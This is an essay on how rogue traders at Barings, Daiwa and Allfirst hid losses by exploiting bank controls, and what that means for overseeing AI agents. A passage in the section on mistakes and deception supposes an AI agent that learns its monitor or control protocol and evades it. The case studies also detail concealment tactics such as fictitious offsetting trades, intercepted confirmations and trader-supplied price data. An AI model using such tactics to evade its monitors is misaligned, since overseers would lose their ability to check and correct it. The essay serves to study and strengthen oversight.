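# Rogue traders who understood their controls, and what they teach about overseeing AI agents

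## How banks check their traders, and why AI oversight raises the same question

A rogue trader is an employee of a bank or securities firm who trades without authority, usually while hiding the trades from those who check them. Unauthorised trading in Singapore cost the British bank Barings £927 million and destroyed it in February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). One London trader at the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank. Both banks had checks on their traders, at least on paper, and the traders understood those checks well enough to get past them for years. People who build and use AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages) face a related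 problem, because an agent may also understand how people oversee it.

### One trade from order to settlement

Banks divide the people who handle trades into three groups. Traders make up the front office, the middle office measures their risk and profit, and the back office confirms, settles and records their trades. The boundaries vary. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), a guide for American bank examiners, describes the middle office as a function that some banks have separated from the back office.

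Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 futures contracts on a share index, and the bank allows this trader a net position of up to €10 million. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal at a later date, and with an index future the two sides settle the difference in cash. If the index stands at 5,000 and each contract gains or loses €10 per point, 100 contracts gain or lose as much as €5 million of shares would.

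The trader first checks that the order fits within the limit. The order then passes the exchange's own risk controls and is matched with a sell order, as described in *Lifecycle of a Futures Trade*, a course from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. A clearing house then steps in between the buyer's and the seller's firms and takes on the risk that one of them fails to pay, as a diagram in Futures Fundamentals' *A Counterparty for Every Trade* shows. The bank now has a financial relationship with an outside institution that keeps its own records, which the trader cannot edit.

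Inside the bank, the trader enters each trade's date, time, instrument, amount, price and counterparty (the other party to the trade). Back-office staff verify the entry before the bank finally accepts it. Control staff can also use the time stamp to compare the trade's price with the market price at that moment, which helps them find trades at odd prices. Nearly all the bank's later calculations start from the trader's entry.

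The middle office then adds the trade to the trader's other positions and compares the total with the limit. *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, a chapter of the same manual, says that control staff who are fully independent of trading should do this, and that traders should get approval from senior managers outside the trading area before going over a limit. The total is normally a net figure, purchases minus sales, because many positions in a large portfolio cancel out and hedging only the remainder costs much less than hedging every trade.

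The next check is confirmation, in which a bank asks the other party to a trade whether the trade exists and on what terms. For a futures trade, the records of the exchange and the clearing house provide most of this confirmation. For a private trade between two banks, the back office sends the terms to the other bank and compares the reply with its own copy. Under the Federal Reserve manual, the request should go to a department outside the other bank's trading room, and the reply should come back to staff who do not trade.

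The clearing house then holds a deposit, or margin, against each open position. It also collects losses and pays out gains every day, so debts don't pile up. CME Group's *Clearing House Activities*, an explainer from the American exchange operator, describes one round of these payments in the middle of the trading day and another in the evening. If the index drops 50 points, our bank pays €50,000 on its 100 contracts. Back-office staff release the payment and should compare the broker's report of deposits and positions with the bank's own books.

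That last comparison is an example of reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same trades, positions or cash to find differences, which bankers call breaks. Staff may compare the trader's position sheet with the bank's general ledger, or the ledger with a broker's statement. Many breaks have routine causes, such as a trade entered late, so staff get used to seeing and clearing them.

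The middle office, often a team called product control, does the daily profit and loss check. The FSA described that team's job at UBS as understanding and validating both the profit and the positions behind it. Controllers revalue each position at the current market price, which they should get from a source other than the trader. They can also ask whether the profit makes sense. A trader with 100 contracts should make or lose about €50,000 when the index moves 50 points, so a profit of €500,000 needs an explanation. Futures prices are public, but unusual derivatives with few buyers have to be valued using models and estimates, which makes the controller's check much weaker.

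Finally, a supervisor receives a report on cancelled, amended and late-entered trades. A cancelled trade may never reach the staff who confirm and settle trades, so this report can be the main trace of it. *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008), a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, lists unusual patterns of cancellations and corrections among its red flags. FINRA found that some firms do not let traders make such changes and leave them to the middle or back office.

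### Dual control and the three lines of defence

Most of these steps rely on dual control, also called segregation of duties, which means that no one person can both carry out a transaction and approve or record it. A trader may type in the first record, as above, but somebody else has to verify it and keep the official books. Under the Federal Reserve manual, people who execute trades should have no authority to sign confirmations, reconcile records, clear transactions or control margin payments. The official inquiry into Barings found that one man effectively ran both the front and back office in Singapore. The Reserve Bank of Australia reported that the inquiry called clear segregation of duties fundamental to any effective control system.

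Banks also arrange their checks in layers, under the name "three lines of defence". At UBS, by the FSA's account, the layers were:

- supervision of the trading desk, together with the operations staff who verified and settled its trades;
- the finance, risk and compliance divisions, including product control;
- internal audit, which examined whether the other controls worked.

Current international guidance uses the same model. In *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*, a 2023 summary from the Bank for International Settlements, the second line reviews and challenges the work of the first, and the third reviews it independently.

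Three layers of checks may give a bank fewer than three chances to find a fictitious trade, meaning a recorded trade that no outside party made. If operations staff accept a trader's explanation and clear a break, product control may never hear about it. If product control and risk management both read the same trade file, a false entry in that file misleads both of them. Dual control has the same weakness, because the second person may see only what the first one typed.

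### A large loss that looks like a small one

This time, the trader with the €10 million limit buys 1,000 contracts, ten times as many as before, and the index falls from 5,000 to 4,800. The trader has also entered a fake sale of 980 contracts.

| | Contracts | Value at 5,000 | Gain or loss at 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchase | +1,000 | +€50 million | −€2,000,000 |
| Fictitious sale | −980 | −€49 million | +€1,960,000 |
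| Net total in the bank's system | +20 | +€1 million | −€40,000 |

The bank has lost €2 million and still holds a position at or near five times the limit. A risk manager who looks at the bottom row sees a trader who is using a tenth of the limit and has made a small loss that day.

The limit check does not help, because it uses the net figure. A limit on gross size, which adds purchases and sales together, would show €99 million. Checking the entry does not help much either, since 5,000 was a real market price. The daily profit and loss check may be the most misleading, because the controller applies the correct price to both trades and gets the correct sum, even though one of the trades does not exist. The report on cancelled and amended trades helps only if the trader later withdraws or changes the false entry and somebody asks why.

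Confirmation could reveal the fake sale if staff ask someone outside the bank. No outside party traded those 980 contracts, so nobody can honestly confirm them. Reconciliation could reveal it too, depending on which records staff compare. They would find a mismatch between the clearing house's statement, which lists 1,000 contracts, and the bank's books, which list a net 20. They would find none between two internal systems that both copied the trader's entry.

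The margin payment is a third route. The clearing house knows only about the real purchase and collects €2 million, while the bank's books show a loss of €40,000. FINRA recommends comparing a trader's positions with the cash that moves to and from counterparties. A big bank pays margin for many desks at once, so somebody has to split the total by desk before the €1.96 million difference is visible.

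These three checks all rely on independent evidence, meaning information about a person's conduct that the person can neither supply nor change. Staff who start from the bank's own list of trades and confirm each one can find an entry with no trade behind it, but they will never find a real trade that the trader left off the list. For that they need documents from outside the bank, such as the other party's confirmation or a broker's statement. According to the Federal Reserve manual, if incoming confirmations go to the trader, they can disappear, and the bank's managers may not learn that the position exists.

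### Checks for mistakes and checks for deception

Most of the checks above would work fairly well on honest mistakes, such as a trader typing 1,000 instead of 100. Hidden trading is harder to catch. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, distinguishes fraud from error by intent and warns that procedures effective for detecting error may not be effective for detecting fraud.

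Part of the reason is that mistakes happen regardless of which trades are checked. If back-office staff review one trade in ten, chosen at random, they should find roughly one mistake in ten. A threshold, the size below which trades are not checked, is also a sensible way to save time when looking for mistakes, because small ones usually cost little. Both arguments fail if someone knows which trades staff will review, or when, or above what size, because that person can keep false entries out of the review. A long record of catching typing errors is then weak evidence about whether the check would catch a fraud, and it may even make the bank too confident.

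When a discrepancy is small, the Federal Reserve manual lets the back office give a copy of the confirmation to the trader, who probably speaks to the other party every day and can sort it out. This is the quickest way to fix an honest mistake, but if the trader caused the discrepancy on purpose, the back office is asking them to investigate their own misconduct. The manual requires independent investigation of significant discrepancies, though a trader who knows what counts as significant has an obvious reason to keep discrepancies below that threshold.

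The IAASB notes that automated controls can reduce accidental errors but that managers can still override them, sometimes leaving little or no visible evidence. The board is concerned with managers who falsify accounts, but the same risk applies to any employee who can change the data that a control uses. In one of the board's examples, an auditor asked a bank to confirm a subsidiary's account and the reply indicated that the account did not exist, which led to the discovery that the company had overstated its cash. But the board cautions that all such replies carry some risk of interception, alteration or fraud, so confirmation is strong evidence only when the person under suspicion cannot interfere with the reply.

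One response is to keep the checks secret. FINRA pointed to a recent case in which a trader's intimate knowledge of "what would—and what would not—trigger heightened scrutiny" may have delayed his detection. It advised firms to limit knowledge of their procedures and to consider changing them when, for example, a back-office employee becomes a trader. This advice is reasonable, but firms can't keep their checks fully secret, because traders have to know their limits, deal with the back office daily, and learn from what they are and aren't asked.

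Mandatory leave relies less on secrecy. Under the policies that FINRA describes, a trader must stay away for a minimum period, typically ten consecutive trading days, with no physical or electronic access to the firm. In theory, hidden trades need constant attention, so reconciliation will probably expose them while the trader is gone. Even a trader who knows the rule may be unable to keep up the concealment. But the firm has to enforce the rule, and in at least one well-publicised case the trader had not taken the full leave in several years.

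The distinction between error and deception also matters for AI agents. A company that lets an agent run code or send messages may use a monitor, a person or program that reviews the agent's actions or written reasoning. It may also adopt an AI control protocol, a set of rules for checking and limiting an agent that should work even if the agent is not trustworthy. The agent may know about these measures from its instructions or training data, or infer them from which actions the company blocks. If it then acted against the company's wishes, a monitor that is good at catching honest mistakes could still miss it, much as a back office that is good at finding typing errors can miss a fictitious trade. The company would need to know how well the monitor performs against an agent that is trying to evade it, and what evidence the monitor has that did not come from the agent.

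## Barings and Daiwa: one person on both sides of the check

Nick Leeson at Barings in Singapore and Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa, a Japanese bank, in New York each traded and also ran the office that recorded his trades. Both banks discovered their losses in 1995. The records support much of the usual view that dual control would have prevented these losses, but they also show that people outside each trader's office either already had strong evidence or could have got it with a single enquiry.

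The main official account of the first case is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented its findings to the House of Commons in a statement printed in Hansard (1995). Leeson declined to cooperate with the inquiry, and legal obstacles kept the board from seeing some of the Singapore documents. The board could not determine his motives or whether he acted alone.

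### Leeson's two jobs in Singapore

According to *From Boom to Bust* (2024), a short history on the website of the broker POEMS, Leeson began his career as a settlement clerk, so he already knew the paperwork when he became a trader. He joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader, and he also ran its back office.

Leeson's authorised business was arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which both listed futures on the Nikkei, the main Japanese share index. When the prices differed slightly, he could buy on one exchange and sell on the other. If the index then fell, Barings would lose money on one exchange and make about the same amount on the other, so managers in London regarded the business as nearly riskless. In fact, Leeson was betting on the direction of the market, and he put the bets in an account numbered 88888.

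Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* summarises a High Court judgment that describes how he used the account. The account held his unauthorised trades and any positions he had failed to match by the end of the day. He also adjusted the prices of legitimate trades at the account's expense, which made his official business look more profitable than it was. Part of the profit admired in London was therefore matched by a loss hidden in the account.

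Leeson had the account left out of the reports sent to London. He also needed its balance to be zero whenever somebody might look at the books, so in most months from February 1993 he cancelled it with false entries at the end of the month and reversed them the next day. A check a few days after the reporting date would probably have shown a loss.

The cumulative loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827 million by 27 February 1995, the day after administrators took over the bank. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia pointed out that Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994, so it might have survived if somebody had found the loss then. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million.

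### The cash that London sent

Leeson could hide a loss in the books, but he still needed cash for the margin payments. SIMEX, the Singapore exchange, required the firm to collect much more margin from customers than it had to deposit with the exchange, and at first he used the surplus. By early 1994 he needed more and began asking Barings' securities company in London for US dollars that were not linked to individual customers.

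These payments were the strongest independent evidence Barings had. Leeson wrote the requests and could give any reason for them, but the money came from London accounts he did not control, and he could not persuade the exchange to accept less. Staff in London could have added up the payments and compared the total with the margin due on the positions he had reported, both for clients and for Barings itself. Any real positions missing from his reports would have shown up as unexplained payments.

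Nobody made that comparison in full. The inquiry found that London advanced the money without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with a known trading position. According to Clarke, managers who examined the supporting information should have discovered that it was meaningless.

The gap was visible in London's books. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) reported, from papers prepared for the bank's administrators, that the unreconciled amount rose from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995. The earlier figure is close to Leeson's hidden loss at the time. The two figures measure different things, so this may be a coincidence, but anyone investigating the £22 million would have been looking in the right place. By the end, London had sent Singapore £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital.

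Nobody reconciled the money, partly because managers generally thought they were lending it to clients. Even so, the figures were strange, because Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million. The credit committee never formally reviewed these loans.

Leeson's authorised business also made large payments seem normal. Arbitrage requires a deposit on each exchange, so the Singapore office would have asked for some cash even if every trade had been genuine. The Reserve Bank of Australia added that four Barings subsidiaries counted sometimes as clients and sometimes as in-house counterparties, and that senior managers in London did not appear to understand the margin rules. Still, the daily gains and losses on matched positions should roughly cancel, so managers should have found it odd that a business meant to carry almost no risk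 kept needing more money.

They had little incentive to look closely. At one point Leeson's arbitrage supposedly produced more than 60 per cent of Barings' worldwide derivatives revenue. On 24 February 1995, two days before the collapse, Barings promised him a bonus of £450,000, according to a case study from the École de Paris du management. He also reported to several managers, and the inquiry found that nobody accepted responsibility for his activities at any time in 1994.

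Barings' failure to catch Leeson is hard to excuse by a lack of data. WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades* described a separate investigation for the Singapore government, which found that Baring Securities received details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades electronically every day. London had Leeson's version of the trades and at least part of the exchange's version, but nobody was responsible for comparing them.

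### Auditors, the exchange and the last six weeks

Barings' internal auditors saw the problem with Leeson's double role and recommended in August 1994 that he give up responsibility for the back office. According to the administrators' papers, they wanted him to stop supervising the accounting immediately. Management did not carry out the recommendation.

The external auditors were less worried. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm audited the subsidiary for 1994 and thought its controls satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation of duties. The inquiry also doubted how well Coopers & Lybrand in London had tested the group's controls. More thorough tests would probably have revealed how little evidence there was to support the funding requests, although the London firm had not finished its 1994 audit when the bank collapsed.

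The High Court judgment concerned Deloitte & Touche's audits of the Singapore subsidiary for 1992 and 1993. The judge did not blame Deloitte for failing to look for open positions in account 88888, because an auditor could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance had none. He did find the firm negligent on two other points, both involving cash. It had accepted an entry that dated a payment 30 September 1992 when the money arrived on 1 October. It had also failed to investigate why, in the 1993 accounts, SIMEX owed the subsidiary more margin than the subsidiary held for its customers. The amount held for customers should have been larger, and the excess owed by SIMEX was margin on positions that belonged to no customer.

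In a letter of 11 January 1995, an executive at the SIMEX exchange complained about a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888, The Independent reported. He had not been able to get an adequate explanation from Barings because Leeson was away, and he suspected that Barings was itself financing the account's positions. The exchange, an outside body with its own records, had identified the hidden account by number more than six weeks before Barings collapsed.

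Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, had been worried about the unreconciled money for some time. He went to Singapore in October 1994 to question Leeson, who arranged at the last minute to be in London. Hawes went again on 6 February 1995, and around then the head of the Singapore office accepted that somebody else should take over settlements. By the exchange's account in the Los Angeles Times (1995), Hawes and a colleague met its officials on 8 February. The officials had raised concerns about the size of the risk, but the visitors reportedly assured them only that Barings had enough credit to meet its obligations.

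On 13 February the head of group risk control told the management committee that a $75 million discrepancy was an "operational error". Barings collapsed 13 days later. It had planned the reform its auditors had asked for in August but had not carried it out.

### Iguchi's statements in New York

Iguchi also started in administration. He joined Daiwa in New York as a clerk in 1976, became a trader in 1984 and took charge of its trading in US government bonds in 1986, according to the *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. He also headed the custody department, which held securities for the bank and its customers. According to a Federal Reserve (1995) notice of charges, based largely on his own confession, he lost money in unauthorised trades, sold securities from the custody accounts to cover the losses, and falsified the branch's records to hide the sales.

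Another bank, Bankers Trust, held the securities and issued correct monthly statements. Usborne (1995) reported in *Dark secret of Mr 52* that the statements went first to Iguchi, who replaced them with forgeries. Everybody else at Daiwa depended on him to pass on the outside evidence.

The losses stayed hidden for 11 years and came to about $1.1 billion. No audit or examination found them. Daiwa learned of them when its president received a letter from Iguchi on 24 July 1995. Daiwa asked Bankers Trust directly what it held only after that letter, and Bankers Trust reported $3.5 billion of securities instead of the $4.6 billion on Iguchi's statement. As far as the public record shows, headquarters or an auditor could have requested this ordinary confirmation in any earlier year.

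American supervisors had noticed Iguchi's double role in 1992 and told Daiwa to end it. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *BANKING & FINANCE* (1995), the examiners did not focus on the possibility that he was using it to hide something. They treated the double role as a weakness to correct, which would have been reasonable if nothing had yet gone wrong.

Accounts differ on whether the branch then separated custody from trading. Ricki Helfer, who chaired the American deposit insurer, the FDIC, told the Senate that the branch's senior managers had told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated the two, while the branch carried on as before. Her testimony, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (Helfer, 1995), treats this as deliberate deception. Time's *A Blown Billion*, however, reported that Daiwa did split the functions in 1993 and that Iguchi told the president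 this had made concealment harder. In Usborne's account, Iguchi formally gave up trading and moved to settlements, but perhaps kept some influence over the trading.

If that middle account is right, Daiwa left Iguchi with the job of handling the records, which mattered more than trading for hiding losses he had already made. Moving him off the trading desk could limit new losses, but it would not reveal the old ones while he still received the statements.

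The Federal Reserve also missed a chance to press the matter. Its staff prepared an enforcement action in 1993 after learning that the branch had deceived them about other things, but dropped it when Daiwa promised to address their concerns. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, disclosed this to the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’*.

The concealment continued after Iguchi confessed. Daiwa waited almost two months to tell the American authorities. Iguchi said in court that at least two senior managers had urged him to continue the cover-up during that time, which the bank denied (Los Angeles Times, 1995). In November 1995 the authorities ordered Daiwa to close its American operations.

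### Two weeks away from the desk

Iguchi almost never took more than two or three days of holiday at a time. His superiors thought this showed dedication. After he confessed, Daiwa officials came to believe he had been afraid of what a colleague might find while he was gone.

In December 1996 American supervisors sent banks the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), which is still in force with a small revision from 2025. The covering letter mentions recent trading losses caused by illegal activities but doesn't name a bank. Helfer testified that supervisors had long encouraged an uninterrupted two-week absence, and that examiners had criticised Daiwa's separate American trust company several times for not following such a policy. Traders at that company had lost about $97 million in the 1980s, and its managers had also hidden those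 losses.

The guidance calls for two consecutive weeks away with no remote access, much like the leave policies that FINRA later described. It covers employees who can carry out transactions, sign for the bank, change its books or influence those who do. Banks may rotate these employees to other work instead. The absence should be long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and colleagues must not carry out instructions from the absent employee. Managers may grant exceptions, but they should record them and tell internal audit.

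In both cases, concealment needed constant attention because new documents kept arriving and somebody had to make them agree with the old ones. Leeson had to remove a balance at the end of most months and put it back the next day. Iguchi had to intercept a genuine statement every month. Usborne put Iguchi's secret trades at some 30,000 over 11 years, or more than 50 a week. A colleague who took over either job would have opened the post and answered the telephone without knowing which papers to hide or having any reason to hide them.

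For this reason the Federal Reserve gives most weight to the requirement that another employee do the absent person's daily work. If nobody does, an absence that the trader chooses can help him hide what he is doing. At Barings, Leeson used a trip in October 1994 to avoid questions, and when SIMEX wanted an explanation in January 1995, he was away and the question was left until he returned.

The timing of the leave also matters. A stand-in who covered two weeks in the middle of a month would have missed Leeson's month-end entries, though the exchange's statements would still have shown the open positions. And leave is only a check if the trader takes it, which Jérôme Kerviel of Société Générale later refused to do.

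Neither Barings nor Daiwa is a direct test of the rule, because no forced absence exposed either man. The amount of upkeep each concealment needed, and what Daiwa's officials later concluded about Iguchi's holidays, are still reasonable evidence for it. The evidence is especially good for Iguchi, because his method depended on getting to the statements before anyone else.

### Would dual control have prevented the losses?

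An independent back office in Singapore would have made Leeson's method much harder. Staff who did not answer to him could have refused the false entries and included account 88888 in the reports to London, and they would have received the exchange's statements themselves. According to the administrators' papers, Leeson told his staff to shred one copy of the account's documents and give him the other, an order he could give only because he was their manager. In New York, separate custody staff could have stopped Iguchi from selling customers' securities and would have seen the real statements from Bankers Trust. His lawyer put the first loss in 1984 at $200,000, and an independent custody department might well have found a loss of about that size.

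The High Court judge took a milder view of the double role, finding that it was usual among small brokers in Singapore and increased the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. But he was deciding how suspicious an auditor should have been in 1992 and 1993, which depends on how often people in Leeson's position cheat, and most presumably don't. Someone who does start to cheat can continue for much longer if he also controls the records.

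A stronger objection to the usual verdict is that Barings already had a form of dual control over the cash. Leeson could request money, but people in London who did not work for him had to release it, and they did so for more than a year without reconciling the requests. A separate settlements manager in Singapore who accepted Leeson's explanations as readily as London did would have added little more than a signature. The judge also found that Barings had failed to train and supervise its back-office staff in Singapore. Mesure (2003), in *Court rules Deloitte was negligent in Barings collapse*, reported that the judge saw a "very high level of fault" in the local management.

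Dual control also has to exist in practice. Barings had the recommendation for about six months and did not act on it. Daiwa's managers told their supervisors that they had separated the two functions, and the supervisors accepted this without establishing who received the custody statements. Dividing work between two subordinates gives limited protection when their managers are willing to deceive, because the managers can tell both of them what to do.

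Dual control also does not stop the first bad trade, because a trader can take an unauthorised position in minutes and the back office sees it only afterwards. That is usually soon enough, and at Barings it would have been for most of the two and a half years. But a quarter of the bank's eventual gross losses fell on one day, so by the final weeks even a prompt discovery might have come too late.

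Full segregation from the start would therefore probably have kept both losses small, provided that the second person received records directly from SIMEX or Bankers Trust and had the authority to act on a discrepancy. That conclusion is much weaker without those conditions, because a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst later got fictitious trades past a back office that he did not run.

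## Allfirst: checks that relied on the trader's own data

John Rusnak traded currencies for Allfirst, the Baltimore subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB). A separate back office confirmed and settled his trades, unlike Leeson, who ran the office that recorded his own. A risk control officer in the middle office reported whether Rusnak was keeping to his limits. He still hid losses for about five years, and they had reached $691.2 million when the bank found them in February 2002.

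The main account is Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), usually called the Ludwig report after Eugene Ludwig, who led the investigation for AIB. His team had 30 days and interviewed about 55 current and former employees, but Rusnak refused to speak to them, and they had no power to compel anyone to talk. They called their findings preliminary, though Ludwig thought the report "complete on the fundamentals", according to The Irish Times' *Signs of Allfirst fraud were there in abundance but nobody noticed*.

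Trading and the controls on it were less separate at Allfirst than they looked. The front, middle and back offices all reported to the treasurer, David Cronin, so he was responsible for both trading profits and the controls on trading. The middle and back offices had once reported to Bob Ray, the head of the front office, and he kept a good deal of influence over them. The people who confirmed trades, collected prices and measured risk did not work for Rusnak, but they got much of their information from him.

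### An asset made from two false trades

Rusnak had told Allfirst that he profited from small price differences between currency options and other currency contracts. The buyer of an option pays a premium for the right, but not the obligation, to exchange currencies at a fixed rate. In most of his real trading, Rusnak simply bet on the direction of exchange rates, and in about 1997 he lost heavily on the yen.

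To hide the losses, he entered fictitious options in pairs, a sale and a purchase with the same supposed counterparty. The premiums were equal, so no cash was due. The option he claimed to have sold expired that day, while the one he claimed to have bought lasted about a month. By evening the liability had dropped off the books, leaving an apparent asset that offset his real losses.

Anyone who understood options could have spotted the problem from the entries alone. The entries showed options with different expiry dates at the same price, even though their prices should have differed. The supposed buyers also kept letting valuable options expire unused, which real banks would almost never do. But Allfirst produced no report on options that expired within a day, and its back-office staff had too little experience to notice that the prices were odd.

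### Confirmations that staff agreed to skip

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. At first, Rusnak forged confirmations from brokers. In September 1998 he mostly stopped, apparently because he had persuaded a back-office employee that the pairs of options did not need confirming.

He argued that no cash changed hands overall. The supposed counterparties were also branches of international banks in Tokyo and Singapore, so the employee would have had to telephone them in the middle of the night. The employee later said that senior treasury staff had agreed to the exemption at a meeting in early 2000. The investigators could not get anyone else to corroborate this and found that the practice had begun well before then.

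The argument makes some sense for payments, because nobody needs to send money if two payments cancel out, but it makes none for confirmation, which is supposed to establish whether the trades exist. The only evidence that the two options offset each other was that Rusnak had entered them that way, so he was supplying the facts that exempted his own trades from the check. The options also expired on different dates, so they did not offset each other properly.

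After the discovery, AIB and Allfirst staff reviewed Rusnak's trades with all 71 of his counterparties. Every trade with 19 Asian counterparties was false. They found no false trades with 47 others. With the remaining five, he had used false entries to remove real trades from the books. A call to any one of the 19 would probably have exposed him.

Back-office staff sometimes asked about a missing confirmation. In about June 2000 they asked about a trade that Rusnak had booked on an earlier date, and he produced a confirmation dated the day they asked. Managers accepted it without considering that he might have made the trade only after the staff asked.

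### Exchange rates from the trader's computer

Allfirst's written policy required the bank to revalue positions using monthly exchange rates from a source independent of the currency traders. A federal bank regulator raised this issue in 1995, and internal auditors raised it again in 1998. Managers then reported that they had fixed it, and a later audit confirmed that the monthly rates were independent.

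Risk control staff used to check printed daily rates from Reuters, the market data supplier. In 2000 an analyst proposed a spreadsheet that would take the rates directly from Reuters and save the manual work. Rusnak said that he needed the rates too, to monitor his risk limit, and suggested a feed from one of his own files. The analyst then built a system that sent the rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and from there to a database that all three offices used.

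Another analyst, from the bank's two-person risk assessment department, noticed this in July 2000. She wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure", and added that traders could manipulate the rates. When she asked why the back office did not get its own rates, her colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a data feed.

She did not alert senior managers then. In spring 2001 she and a colleague asked Rusnak for the spreadsheet and saw immediately that the cells for the yen and the euro, his two main currencies, did not take their values directly from Reuters. Their department downgraded its rating of market risk controls from "Good" to "Weak", but the more prominent overall rating fell only to "Acceptable". The back office began using an independent download in October 2001, about 14 months after she first saw the problem.

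Nobody went back to see whether Rusnak had used the false rates. Internal auditors took comfort from the fact that his rates matched the market when the bank fixed the system. AIB's trading experts later found that he had manipulated them, apparently until April 2001, around the time the analysts obtained the spreadsheet. The false rates had helped to keep his reported losses below the monthly limit at which he would have had to stop trading. The auditors' comparison was accurate, but it tested Rusnak's behaviour after he had reason to expect a test. (Falsified broker quotes later undermined a similar price check at the bank Macquarie.)

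### A risk figure that used positions he reported

Allfirst's main measure of Rusnak's risk was value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. The bank's model generated 1,000 hypothetical sets of exchange rates and volatilities, calculated the profit or loss on his positions under each, and took the tenth-worst result. If that result was a loss of $1.5 million, the bank would expect a larger loss in only about 1 per cent of cases.

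Rusnak's VaR limit was $1.55 million, according to the investigators, and by the bank's figures he rarely exceeded it. Fictitious options that seemed to hedge his real trades lowered the calculated VaR. The quality of the model had little to do with this, since a model can only apply its scenarios to the positions that staff give it.

Rusnak also distorted the figure more crudely, with false "holdover" trades, which he said he had made after the daily cut-off. The employee who calculated the figure used a spreadsheet that drew on Rusnak's computer and included these trades, although Rusnak never entered them in the bank's trading system. AIB finance staff later sampled 58 days over three months and found holdover positions on 52 of them.

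Real holdovers would have appeared among the next day's trades, so simply comparing the trader's reported holdovers with those trades would have caught him. Nobody made this comparison, although internal audit and risk control knew that he often reported holdovers. He sometimes left the same holdover in place for three days. Only one full-time employee measured the risk of Allfirst's currency trading, and the investigators described her as extremely inexperienced and poorly supported.

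The error also reached the committee of senior managers that oversaw the bank's financial risks, because VaR limits were the only figures specific to currency risk in its papers. Staff also used Rusnak's entries to calculate his daily profit and compare it with his loss limit, according to the federal indictment, *United States of America v. John M. Rusnak* (US District Court for the District of Maryland). The profit, the risk figure and the loss-limit check therefore all depended on Rusnak's data, and their agreement showed mainly that he had been consistent. Managers who saw a modest profit, a modest risk figure and no breach of the loss limit might still reasonably have felt reassured.

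### The one option that auditors tested

In August 2000 internal auditors sampled 25 transactions to check whether the back office had confirmed them properly. Most were exchange-traded products, which carried relatively little confirmation risk. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. At the time, about half of the 63 currency options on Allfirst's books were false. The previous year's audit had not sampled any of Rusnak's trades.

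With half the options false, the chance that five chosen at random would all be genuine is about one half multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 32. A random sample of five would therefore have included at least one false option about 97 per cent of the time.

| Currency options tested | Chance of including a false one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 97% |

The exact chance with five options is slightly higher, because the auditors would not pick the same option twice. The investigators made a similar calculation and got over 95 per cent. The auditors could have kept their sample at 25 by replacing four of the exchange-traded products with options.

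Finding the fraud then would have saved a lot of money. Rusnak's hidden losses were $89.8 million at the end of 1999 and $300.8 million at the end of 2000, and more than half of the eventual total came after 2000.

The calculation assumes that Rusnak could not predict which options the auditors would choose, and that any false option they chose would fail the test. The second assumption is doubtful. According to the indictment, Rusnak rented a mailbox in New York under the name David Russell in January 2001 and gave bank staff that name and address as the contact for a fictitious option. The bank sent a letter there asking "Russell" to confirm the trade directly to its outside auditors. Rusnak collected the letter, signed a false confirmation and sent it to the auditors. These are prosecutors' allegations, but PLANSPONSOR's *Rogue Currency Trader Gets Jail Time* reports that he later pleaded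 guilty to one count of bank fraud in a plea bargain.

If the trader could have faked the reply for half of his false options, each option tested would have had a 25 per cent chance of exposing him instead of 50 per cent, and testing five would have caught him about 76 per cent of the time. If he could have faked every reply, a larger sample would not have helped.

The current American standard, *AS 2310* (2023), from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors, addresses this risk. Auditors should themselves choose the items, make sure each request has the right address, send it and receive the reply. In the mailbox episode the reply did go straight to the auditors, but this gave no protection because Rusnak had supplied the address.

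### New controls and how he got round them

Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz concluded that Rusnak found ways around changes in control procedures throughout the fraud. The false exchange rates may be one example, since the timing suggests he stopped using them because the analysts had asked for his spreadsheet. Other episodes fit the same pattern.

From 1999 Rusnak did most of his real trading through prime brokerage accounts, in which a large bank settled his trades with other firms and combined them into one contract with Allfirst, settled in cash once a month. That spring the back office complained that it could not get confirmations for these trades, and Cronin had Rusnak suspended from using the accounts. Rusnak soon resumed, after Ray promised that he and another manager would review every trade and the reason for it. The investigators found no evidence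 that they did. Rusnak then entered false trades in the records of these accounts and reversed them before the monthly settlement.

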